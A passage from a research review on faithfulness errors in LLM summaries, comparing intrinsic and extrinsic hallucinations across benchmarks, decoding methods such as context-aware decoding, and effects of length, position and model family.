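OLMo made 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors. In a further sample of 50 of its errors, 23 (46%) were extrinsic. Seven of these added information about time, much as systems trained on XSum learned to name a day or a year that the article never gave. Twenty of the 23 contained a fact specific enough to look for elsewhere. Ravichander and colleagues searched for each of these facts in OLMo's pretraining data, which are public. They read ten relevant documents per fact and found no evidence for any of the additions.

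That result is only weak evidence against the idea that OLMo was repeating facts from its pretraining corpus. Ten documents are a tiny sample of that corpus, and a document can imply a fact without stating it in similar words.

The OLMo figures also allow an estimate of how often the other nine models' errors were extrinsic. If 46% of OLMo's errors are extrinsic, its 11 extrinsic errors imply about 24 OLMo statements in the original 100. The error rates suggest a similar number, about 22, because OLMo's 9% is 22% of the ten models' combined rates. That leaves about 76 statements from the other models, of which only 6, or 8%, were extrinsic. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together supplied only about a dozen of the 100 statements. The 83% figure therefore mainly describes open models and is weak evidence about proprietary ones.

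Nor does a high intrinsic *share* conflict with the finding that proprietary LLMs make intrinsic errors at a low *rate*. Suppose that the 8% holds for GPT-4. Then 1,000 facts from each model would contain roughly these errors:

| | OLMo 7B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported facts | 90 | 30 |
| Intrinsic errors | 49 | 28 |
| Extrinsic errors | 41 | 2 |
| Intrinsic share | 54% | 92% |

GPT-4 would make over 40% fewer intrinsic errors than OLMo, although nearly all the errors it did make would be intrinsic.

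### Why UniSumEval's LLMs have so many more extrinsic errors

The reported shares of extrinsic errors still conflict. On UniSumEval's long texts, 56% of the errors by open LLMs and 75% of those by proprietary LLMs were extrinsic, compared with 17% for the ten models in Ravichander and colleagues' study.

The choice of judge explains part of this. GPT-3.5 probably missed a larger share of the extrinsic errors than of the intrinsic ones, as Zhong and Litman's LLM judges did on UniSumEval's proprietary summaries. Extrinsic errors made up 75% of all errors in those summaries but only 43% of the errors the judges caught. The bias was much smaller for open LLMs, where the shares were 56% and 51%, and open LLMs supplied most of Ravichander and colleagues' sample. Leaving out ambiguous cases may also have removed more extrinsic errors than intrinsic ones, since it is often unclear whether a reader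 could infer an added detail.

The two teams would also label some errors differently. Ravichander and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the model processed the article's information incorrectly, and cite Maynez and colleagues for the distinction. A statement that wrongly joins two things in the article fits this definition, but a UniSumEval annotator could reasonably call it an out-of-article error if the article doesn't contradict it.

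Bao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a passage stating that "Hourglass" is a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and that *Hourglass* is James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o wrote that the song is featured on Taylor's album. This error is intrinsic by the origin test, because every name comes from the passage, but extrinsic by the contradiction test, because the passage doesn't rule out that the song is on the album. If most LLM errors come from combining parts of the source in this way, the choice of test could determine whether a large share of them count as intrinsic or extrinsic.

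Counting atomic facts can also increase the number of intrinsic errors. Suppose a summary of the museum story begins "The Lantern Gallery in Oslo will close on Monday for roof repairs." A program might split this into three facts: the Lantern Gallery is in Oslo, it will close on Monday, and it is closing for roof repairs. All three have the wrong name, so one wrong word counts as three intrinsic errors. An annotator who labels sentences would record one. An invented sentence that makes a single claim, such as "The museum has 90,000 visitors a year", counts once under either method. If a model invents long, detailed sentences, counting atomic facts can increase the number of extrinsic errors instead.

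Evidence from other news summaries does not support subject matter as the explanation for the rest of the difference, even though Ravichander and colleagues used only news and UniSumEval covers nine domains. Ramprasad and colleagues took 50 articles each from news, US legal bills and medical research, and found more extrinsic errors in the news summaries than in the other two domains. In law and medicine, the errors more often came from an apparent misunderstanding of the source.

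| | News | Legal bills | Medical papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences per summary | 3.43 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Inconsistent sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Share of sentences that are inconsistent | 13% | 11% | 4% |

The percentages are calculated from the averages Ramprasad and colleagues report. Flan-T5-XL made more errors than GPT-3.5, but both models followed the same pattern across domains. Summaries of medical papers also copied the most from their sources, which leaves less room for invented content.

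The medical figure is encouraging but is based on few errors. With two models and 50 papers, an average of 0.16 means about 16 inconsistent sentences, too few to divide reliably into types. The lawyers and doctors also agreed poorly on which sentences were inconsistent. Some of their comments describe problems that fit neither class, such as a summary that contains no specific misreading but misleads by turning a specific statement into a general one.

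Some of the news articles came from XSum, where the source articles lack their opening sentence. An LLM may fill in the missing who, where and when, which would add extrinsic errors. It is less likely to do so with CNN/DailyMail articles, which are complete. This might explain why the two results on news differ, but Ramprasad and colleagues' paper doesn't report results for the two collections separately.

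Niu and colleagues' annotators divided errors into conflicts with the source and "baseless" information that the source does not support. Each type has an evident and a subtle form. A subtle conflict replaces a term with one that has different implications or severity, while a subtle baseless statement adds an inferred detail or a sentiment. Baseless information was considerably more common than conflict in their dataset, which includes answers to questions and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries, and the difference was largest for answers. Niu and colleagues count true additions as errors, including the correct name of a local official if the source omits it.

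The published breakdown of error types is by task rather than by model, so it doesn't show whether the 60 faulty spans in GPT-3.5's news summaries differ in type from the 828 in Mistral's. Each span has a type label, so another researcher could count the types by model.

The kinds of error depend on the task as well as the text. Ravichander and colleagues also asked the LLMs to simplify passages, and examined 100 unsupported statements from the better models. Of these, 49% inserted new information, 49% replaced information that was in the passage, and 7% left something out in a way that created an unsupported claim (a statement could belong to more than one group). Insertions roughly correspond to extrinsic errors, so much the same models that rarely added facts to news summaries often did so when simplifying. Simplifying a text requires explaining things, which easily brings in outside knowledge.

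### Difficult passages and welcome additions

Average error rates on ordinary news don't show how LLMs handle difficult sources. To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues looked for such sources among passages that ten LLMs had already summarised. They ran several automatic checkers on the summaries and favoured passages for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten. They then removed noisy passages, such as those containing advertisements, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

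Most of the passages are short, and the median length in the wider collection they come from is 184 words. Some were written to trick a model, for example by describing two unrelated people in the same profession.

The table gives the percentage of summaries under each label. Each summary counts only under its worst label, so one with both a benign addition and an unwanted error counts as unwanted.

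| | Consistent | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Proprietary** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 13 | 13 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 21 | 13 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31 | 5 | 8 | 56 |
| **Open** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 32 | 13 | 7 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23 | 11 | 13 | 53 |
| Phi-3-mini | 20 | 5 | 9 | 65 |
| Command-R | 8 | 8 | 16 | 68 |
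| Mistral 7B | 16 | 7 | 8 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 7 | 5 | 73 |

These rates are far higher than those on ordinary articles because of how Bao and colleagues chose the passages. They are useful for comparing models on the same hard material, but they don't mean that 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of ordinary articles are misleading.

Whether a model is proprietary or open explains little of the ranking by itself. The proprietary models have an average unwanted rate of 47% and the open ones 63%, but most of the open models are small. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest Llama tested, has the same unwanted rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a lower one than Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o leads Llama-3.1 70B by only six summaries out of 75 per model.

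The unwanted class contains both intrinsic errors and false extrinsic ones, and Bao and colleagues do not publish the two separately for each model. The benign column gives only partial information about extrinsic errors. Most benign statements are additions, and UniSumEval's annotators would probably class many of them as out-of-article errors. A benign addition was the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, four times the rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If benign and questionable statements count as errors, Claude falls from joint third place to seventh.

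The two proprietary models differ more from each other on this measure than Claude does from Llama-3.1 70B. A strict rule against additions will therefore penalise some models much more than others, even when they misread their sources equally often.

Two of Bao and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to distinguish unwanted extrinsic errors from benign additions. One passage states that "77,984 cases have been confirmed" by 22 February 2020, in China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases "of the disease", which the annotators labelled as unwanted extrinsic. In the other example, the summary calls *Finding Dory* a film, which the passage never states outright, and the annotators labelled this as benign. Both additions are true, and most readers would infer both. Under the scheme's definition, an extrinsic error must be false, so the first label looks like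 a mistake.

The clear intrinsic errors are mostly small distortions. One source reports that the actress Sheryl Lee appeared in *Cafe Society* in 2016 "and also completed" a revival of *Twin Peaks* (2017). The summary states that she reprised the role in 2017, but that is the year the series was released. Checking that every name and number in the summary also appears in the source would not catch this error.

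Mistral 7B made a stranger error with a passage about the drummer Brad Wilk, who helped found Rage Against the Machine. The passage shortens the band's name to "Rage", then separately describes Rage, a German heavy metal band. Mistral's summary included a warning that the passage had wrongly described Rage Against the Machine as German. The model had merged the two bands and corrected a mistake that the passage did not contain, although it is true that Rage Against the Machine is not German.

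LLMs seem prone to adding information when they summarise short passages. Bao and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that some models had higher rates of unwanted errors on shorter passages. When they read a random sample, they found that the LLMs had often added information that was hard to check even with outside sources. In news, however, Niu and colleagues found that longer articles led to more errors. Both results could hold if models have more to mix up in a long article but too little to write about in a very short one.

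### Models from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on newer LLMs comes mainly from automatic leaderboards, which report how often models make errors but not what kind. The version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* last updated in August 2025 ranks LLMs by how often their summaries contain an unsupported statement, as detected by a model called HHEM-2.1.

On the 750 FaithBench summaries, HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of only 55%, where guessing would give 50%. This was an unusually harsh test, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. The leaderboard's ranking of the ten LLMs was broadly similar to the human ranking, so it may be useful for comparing models even if it is unreliable on individual summaries. Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark, whose articles it keeps private, to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4.

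*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces a second leaderboard from the same company, with a judge called FaithJudge. This is an LLM that sees examples of errors marked by people before it assesses a new text. The leaderboard covers summaries, answers based on supplied documents, and text written from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for these models:

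| Model | Access | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Open | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | Proprietary | 11.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Proprietary | 12.5% |
| Grok-3 | Proprietary | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 16.1% |
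| Llama-3.3 70B | Open | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 20.7% |

The rates probably combine all three tasks, which makes them hard to apply to summaries. In Niu and colleagues' dataset, 69% of the texts written from structured data contained an error, compared with 30% of the summaries, so how well a model writes from such data could strongly affect its ranking.

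With that reservation, the list doesn't suggest that reasoning models are less faithful. R1, o3-mini and the two Gemini models normally reason at length before they answer, and they have four of the six lowest rates. They differ from the other models in many ways besides reasoning, so the list can't show that reasoning helped.

The open models average 16% and the proprietary ones 12%. But R1 did better than every OpenAI model on the list, and Llama-3.3 70B was within a percentage point of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among models with similar abilities, the gap in overall error rates between open and proprietary LLMs is small, and either group can be ahead.

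A single rate also doesn't show the type of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 16% could consist largely of misreadings, or largely of benign additions like those in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries. The two would need different corrections, and many readers would mind the additions much less.

MSumBench provides the best evidence on whether open and proprietary LLMs make different types of error. In English, its open and proprietary models from 2024 were almost equally faithful and showed no significant difference in error distribution. The models in UniSumEval were less evenly matched in ability, with Phi-2 and Mistral 7B compared against GPT-4-turbo. This suggests that the higher share of extrinsic errors among UniSumEval's proprietary models reflected their greater ability, or the difficulty of labelling their errors, more than the fact that they were proprietary.

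*LongNovel* includes newer models, but its error counts don't show how often any model makes each type of error, because the researchers deliberately balanced the eight types. The benchmark tests how well LLMs *detect* errors in summaries of novels up to about 100,000 tokens long. Of its 600 test summaries, 232 came from GLM-4-9B-chat, Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o, 156 were human-written summaries into which LLMs had inserted errors of chosen types, and 212 were condensed versions of human-written summaries.

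The detection results show that current LLMs are not reliable enough to supply the missing counts. On the longest novels, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. Some judges flagged faithful summaries because they used different words from the novel or left out minor details. Others failed to recognise that a general description correctly summed up a series of actions in the story. If a summariser makes few errors, false alarms like these could easily outnumber its real mistakes.

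No published annotation appears to divide the summary errors of the leading models of late 2026 into intrinsic and extrinsic. The nearest is probably the 2025 study that applied UniSumEval's labels to book summaries and found that 95% of the errors were extrinsic. That figure and Ravichander and colleagues' 17% both describe LLMs, but the texts (books and news articles), models and annotators differed, so the two figures don't form a trend. Establishing a trend would require the same annotators to label older and newer models' summaries of the same texts.

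## What error types reveal about causes

Researchers use the labels intrinsic and extrinsic to diagnose summarisation systems as well as to describe their summaries. Maynez and colleagues tentatively blamed intrinsic errors on a poor representation of the document, and extrinsic errors on a generator that relies on learned patterns instead of the document. Later experiments give this explanation little support, mainly because the same cause can produce either type. Counting the two types therefore doesn't reliably show an engineer which part of the system to repair.

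Two of the systems that Maynez and colleagues compared, TranS2S and BertS2S, differ mainly in that BertS2S started from BERT's pretrained weights. Comparing them comes close to testing whether intrinsic errors come from representing the article poorly. BertS2S's summaries matched the references much better, with a ROUGE-1 score of 38.4 against 32.3. If it also represented the articles better, it should have made clearly fewer intrinsic errors. But its intrinsic error rate was only about two percentage points lower, which is not a significant difference, and its extrinsic error rate was four points lower.

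This doesn't refute the causal reading, because ROUGE measures understanding poorly and BERT's weights went into both the encoder, which reads the article, and the decoder, which writes the summary. In most LLMs, a single network reads the source and writes the summary, so the diagnosis no longer identifies a particular component.

### One cause, either label

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on short statements about Czech and Slovak subjects, some with details deliberately changed. When one input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. This contradicts the input, so it counts as an intrinsic error under the contradiction test.

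If the input had given no date and the model had added 1620 anyway, the error would be extrinsic, because the input would neither support nor contradict the date. The cause would be the same, since the model would still have drawn the date from memory.

The origin test works better for this pair, since 1620 comes from outside the source both times. But it fails for "President Obama". The journalist who wrote that was using background knowledge, yet under the origin test the error counts as intrinsic because both terms were in the article.

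Misreading can also cause either type of error. Suppose a summariser loses track of the sentence saying who will pay in the museum story, but still has to complete "The repairs will be paid for by". It might insert Anna Berg, who appears elsewhere in the story, or the Norwegian government, based on associations it learned in training. By the origin test, Anna Berg would be an intrinsic error and the Norwegian government an extrinsic one.

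Research on the internal workings of LLMs points the same way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two mechanisms that earlier work had causally validated. In one, attention heads, which carry information from earlier text, fail to retain source content as the model writes. In the other, feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model has memorised, overwrite the source content with that knowledge. These mechanisms seem similar to the two causes that Maynez and colleagues proposed. But a model that has lost the source content must still write something, and it can draw on either memory or another part of the source.

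### Prior knowledge against the source

Kochelka and colleagues tested how often memory overrides the input in data-to-text generation, where a model turns a list of facts into sentences. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a battle, "date" and a year. They prepared three versions of each list: a factual one, a counterfactual one with real names and dates swapped in at random, and a fictional one with invented entities. Nine open LLMs turned the lists into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and Kimi K3 scored the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

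Memory made very little difference. The average score was 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Even this gap may not be real. Compared with human annotators, Kimi was too generous by 0.35 points on factual inputs but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones, and that bias is almost four times the size of the effect. (The human sample contained an unusual number of difficult outputs, so the correction doesn't transfer exactly.)

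The study also reports that small and medium models added unsupported information about twice as often with fictional data, while large models were stable. That result needs care, because it groups the inputs by what each model *guessed* they were when asked. This table gives the percentage of outputs with unsupported information according to Kimi K3 and a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | Guessed factual | Guessed fictional | Guessed counterfactual |
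| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Kimi K3** | | | |
| Large models | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Medium models | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Small models | 3.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | | | |
| Large models | 3.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Medium models | 6.9 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Small models | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

The small models guessed correctly 33% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. One of them, Tiny Aya, labelled 78% of its inputs fictional, so it accounted for roughly four-fifths of the small models' "fictional" group and only about a twentieth of their "factual" group. The 12.8% therefore mostly reflects Tiny Aya, and comparing it with the 3.6% mostly compares that weak model with two others. The second judge's results also differ for the large models, whose rate triples between the first column and the last. Kochelka and colleagues attribute such differences to the judges.

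An error like the replaced date could certainly occur in a summary. The low rates are harder to apply to summaries, because each input had at most nine facts and the model had to include them all, so it had nothing to select or condense. Many of the facts were also obscure. Even the large models identified the type of input only 52% to 54% of the time, so they often had no firm memory that could conflict with the data.

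Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed in *Task Matters* that the type of task matters a great deal. They kept the facts fixed and varied what models had to do with them. They found questions that a model answered consistently, then wrote passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

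Passages that contradicted what a model had learned made almost no difference when it only had to copy the relevant sentence, but every model did worse on them when it had to answer from the passage in its own words or by inference. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with what it had learned. The passage also affected GPT-5.2's answers when it was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89% with agreeing passages and 34% with plausible contradictions.

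Extractive summarisation resembles the copying task, while abstractive summarisation resembles the second task, so a model's memory should be more likely to interfere when it rewrites a source than when it copies from it. This difference may also explain the small effect in the data-to-text study, where models were told to preserve every value exactly. But Sun and colleagues tested multiple-choice answers, not summaries, and the sources people summarise rarely contradict well-known facts.

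According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), earlier results look contradictory, because some researchers found that models rely too much on memory and others that they usually follow the text. One finding the survey cites could reconcile these results. LLMs readily accept a coherent text when it is the only evidence, as a single news article usually is, but favour their memory when the supplied texts include evidence on both sides, as a set of conflicting reports does.

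### The weight given to the source

If a model follows its expectations because it gives the source too little weight, increasing that weight should make its summaries more faithful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a way to do this without further training. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every word, once with the source and once without it. Each run gives every candidate word $w$ a score, and the method combines the two:

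$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\,s_{\text{without}}(w)$$

Softmax then turns the combined scores into probabilities. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary generation, and larger values favour words that the source makes more likely. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries.

Two word choices in a summary of the museum story serve as an example, with invented scores. In the first, the model has written "A storm damaged the roof in", and the next word could be "March", which is correct, or "January", which the model tends to predict because storms are common in winter. The second choice is whether the summary names the "council" or the "director" as the one who will pay.

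| | March | January | Chance of "March" | Council | Director | Chance of "council" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the source | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Without the source | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Combined, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.75 | 2.5 | 56% | 2.75 | 3.05 | 43% |

For "March", the calculation is $1.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.75$. The method corrects the date because "January" scores just as highly without the source, so the source contributed nothing to its score. The method makes the second decision slightly worse. With the source, the model raises the scores of both "council" and "director", but it mistakenly raises "director" more, and giving the source more weight amplifies that mistake.

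Both wrong words contradict the museum story, so both would be intrinsic errors under the contradiction test. Under the origin test, "January" is extrinsic and "director" is intrinsic. In principle, context-aware decoding should reduce errors that come from expectations but do little for errors that come from mixing up details in the source. The origin test would separate these two kinds of error better than the contradiction test.

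No published result from this line of work seems to test that prediction. Shi and colleagues scored summaries with automatic metrics that don't separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors. Their method, context-aware decoding, raised faithfulness scores for all eight models they tried, on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, LLaMA 30B rose from 77 to 88 on CNN/DailyMail and from 48 to 66 on XSum. Flan-T5 improved less, by two to five points. In one XSum example, ordinary decoding gave an actor's age at death as 82, a detail missing from the printed extract of the article. Context-aware decoding left the age out and named two series he had appeared in. The method should remove this kind of extrinsic error, but one example can't show how often it does.

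Later variants change how much weight the source gets. AdaCAD sets $\alpha$ automatically, using a larger value when the predictions with and without the source differ more. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to every word that occurs in the source. In the simplest version, every such word gets the same bonus, so the balance between "council" and "director" doesn't change. A more elaborate version gives larger bonuses to words that receive more of the model's attention.

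They compared these methods on summaries and on questions whose supporting document had been altered to give a random wrong answer, which a faithful model should repeat. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

| | CNN/DailyMail (FactKB) | XSum (FactKB) | Altered documents (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-aware decoding | 97.3 | 26.9 | 44.9 |
| AdaCAD | 90.0 | 38.8 | 74.2 |
| Same bonus for every source word | 98.9 | 54.4 | 26.0 |

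AdaCAD was by far the best of the three methods at making the model follow a document that contradicted its memory, but the fixed bonus gave much better summaries as measured by FactKB. If unfaithful summaries came mainly from memory overriding the source, we would expect the same method to do best at both. This suggests that summarisation errors have other important causes, although the methods also differ in other ways and FactKB is only an automatic score.

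A system's expectations can also come from a topic rather than a particular fact. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an article in which a business leader predicts a successful 2017 for many Scottish firms. The summary reported "a warning about the outlook", apparently because warnings are common in economic news. This error contradicts the source, although it came from the system's expectations. An earlier method that subtracts a word's general probability had failed to prevent it. Chae and colleagues instead subtract the word's probability given three keywords from the article, and only when the system is uncertain.

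That fixed the example, but BART's average faithfulness score on XSum rose only from 60.0 to 60.8. When they checked 500 summaries, 46% still had errors. About a quarter of the faulty summaries had keywords that fitted the topic but got a number, name or statistic wrong. Knowing what is typical of a topic doesn't help much with details that differ in every article.

### Length and position

A model has more information to miss or confuse in a long source, so if the causal reading is right, longer documents should lead to more intrinsic errors. The evidence on length is mixed, and none of the experiments below reports intrinsic and extrinsic errors separately.

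Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four LLMs summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Article length had little effect on faithfulness. For long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the faithfulness score was 83% at 1,000 tokens and 87% at 8,000, with no clear trend in between. Position within the summary had a larger effect. With 8,000-token articles, the first fifth of Llama's summaries scored 0.76 and the last fifth 0.61. For every model except Mistral 7B, summaries of 100 to 200 words also became less faithful towards the end, by similar amounts for short and long articles.

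The human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries that Yang and colleagues checked dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so the decline does not seem to be a general feature of summaries, even though journalists also put the most important facts first. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model attends more and more to its own earlier words. Llama gave the final sentence of the summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral spread its attention evenly. This comparison covers only two models, so it can show at most a correlation.

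A decoding experiment makes the explanation less certain. AdaCAD improved the first four-fifths of Llama's summaries but left the last fifth at 0.64. Context-aware methods such as AdaCAD subtract what the model would write without the source, including any continuation of its own text, so they should help here. AdaCAD may have failed to improve the last fifth because it corrects least when the predictions with and without the source are similar, as they are when the model has stopped using the source. Summarising the article in chunks and merging the results worked better, raising the last fifth to 0.75.

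The scoring could exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several points may score badly.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, looked at position in the source. Their best experiment keeps the documents the same and changes only their order, which isolates the effect of position. GPT-4o summarised each set with the most important documents at the beginning, in the middle or at the end:

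| Faithfulness score | Beginning | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper abstracts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| News (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Papers from arXiv, by section | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed), by section | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for the important documents in only two of the five collections. The one large effect was on SummHay, where moving them from the beginning to the end of about 88,000 words raised the score by 22 points. Both orders contained the same facts, so the content can't explain the difference. GPT-4o evidently used the end of a very long input better than the beginning.

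Adding documents is a less clean test of length, because it also changes the content. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) increased the number of documents from two to ten, and most models' error rates changed by no more than five percentage points. They also counted points that were off the requested topic or too general as errors, so these rates measure more than faithfulness. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and in August 2026 *LongNovel* still described how hallucinations change with context length as largely unexplored.

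### Details and conclusions the source does not license

Sometimes the task itself calls for information that the source lacks. The redaction test in UniSumEval did this, and Belem and colleagues did it more directly by asking for summaries on a subtopic that the documents never discussed. Despite instructions to reply that they found nothing, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a summary up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%, while the open Llama 3.1 70B correctly declined up to 71% of the time. An off-topic summary can still be faithful, so these are not rates of extrinsic error, but they show that a request can lead a model to produce content when there is nothing relevant to summarise. The model doesn't need to have memorised a particular fact to do this, which fits Ravichander and colleagues' failure to find OLMo's added facts in its pretraining data.

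A model can also draw a broader conclusion than the one in its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity or a limit on who was studied, turning a past-tense result into a present-tense one, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "62% of the patients in the trial recovered" might become "patients recover with this treatment".

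Such a sentence is intrinsic under the origin test, because it uses the source's own terms, but extrinsic under the contradiction test, because the source doesn't rule it out. Some readers would accept it as ordinary simplification. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening as a departure from the source, without judging whether the evidence justified it.

The most useful results for finding causes come from changing one condition at a time. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Such a conclusion appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and in 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. The poor results therefore don't come from users forgetting to ask for accuracy.

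The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. A model has the same text and knowledge at both settings, so neither poor reading nor prior knowledge alone explains the difference. It suggests that models often gave the more careful wording a high probability, but random sampling selected other wording. However, only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0, and the chat websites most people use don't let them change the setting.

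### Why comparing families cannot isolate a cause

Older systems, open LLMs and proprietary LLMs differ in size, training data, instruction tuning and age. One or more of these differences could explain why GPT-4-turbo made fewer intrinsic errors than BART in UniSumEval. Adding more models to each family doesn't help identify which ones if the new models differ in the same ways.

Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.3 70B come from the same developer and have the same number of parameters, yet the newer model did worse. Relative to the original abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.6 times as high for Llama 2 and about 39 times as high for Llama 3.3. Size can't explain this difference. It isn't a general effect of model age either, because three versions of Claude, from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not differ significantly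 from the abstracts. Training probably matters, but the data and tuning both changed between the two Llama models, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Model size does not have a consistent effect on faithfulness. In the data-to-text study, larger models were generally more faithful. But when Shi and colleagues asked models to answer from altered documents, the larger version did worse in all three model families without instruction tuning. For example, LLaMA 13B gave the answer in the altered document 11.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% for LLaMA 30B. Larger models may read the source better but also have more memorised knowledge that can conflict with it, so the effect of size would depend on which matters more in the task.

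Researchers can also inspect open models more closely than proprietary ones. Context-aware decoding requires the model's score for every possible next word, and studies of attention require its internal values. The experiments described above used open models for both. Explanations of errors in proprietary models are therefore based on their output, and a mechanism found in Llama may not work the same way in GPT or Claude.

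### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of reference divergence by training copies of one model on the same articles with different references. One copy would get the original references, such as "The Lantern Museum in Oslo will close on Monday for roof repairs". Another would get versions without the unsupported details, such as "The Lantern Museum will carry out roof repairs". A third would get the original references with the same number of *supported* words removed instead, because shorter references alone might reduce errors. Annotators would then label intrinsic and extrinsic errors in the summaries without knowing which copy wrote each one.

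If divergence causes only extrinsic errors, the second copy should make fewer of them than the first but just as many intrinsic errors. Goyal and Durrett's training experiment came close to this design, but they reported only total errors. The same approach works for instruction tuning, by comparing a base model with a tuned copy.

To separate memory from misreading, researchers could alter one document. Suppose that an article gives the date of the Battle of White Mountain and also mentions a treaty signed in another year. Each cause predicts a different mistake:

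| Version of the article | If the model relies on memory | If the model mixes up the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real date, 1620 | No visible error | Gives the battle the treaty's year |
| Date changed to 1650 | Writes 1620 | Gives the battle the treaty's year |
| Date removed | Adds 1620 | Gives the battle the treaty's year |

A second set of articles would describe an invented battle. This should eliminate errors from memory but not those from mixing up the source. Kochelka and colleagues used real, altered and invented facts, but they did not remove facts, and their short lists left little to mix up.

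Both mistakes in the middle row contradict the article, so an annotator using the contradiction test would call both intrinsic. Only the comparison between versions reveals the cause. The design also needs no access to a model's weights or scores, so researchers could run it on both open and proprietary LLMs.
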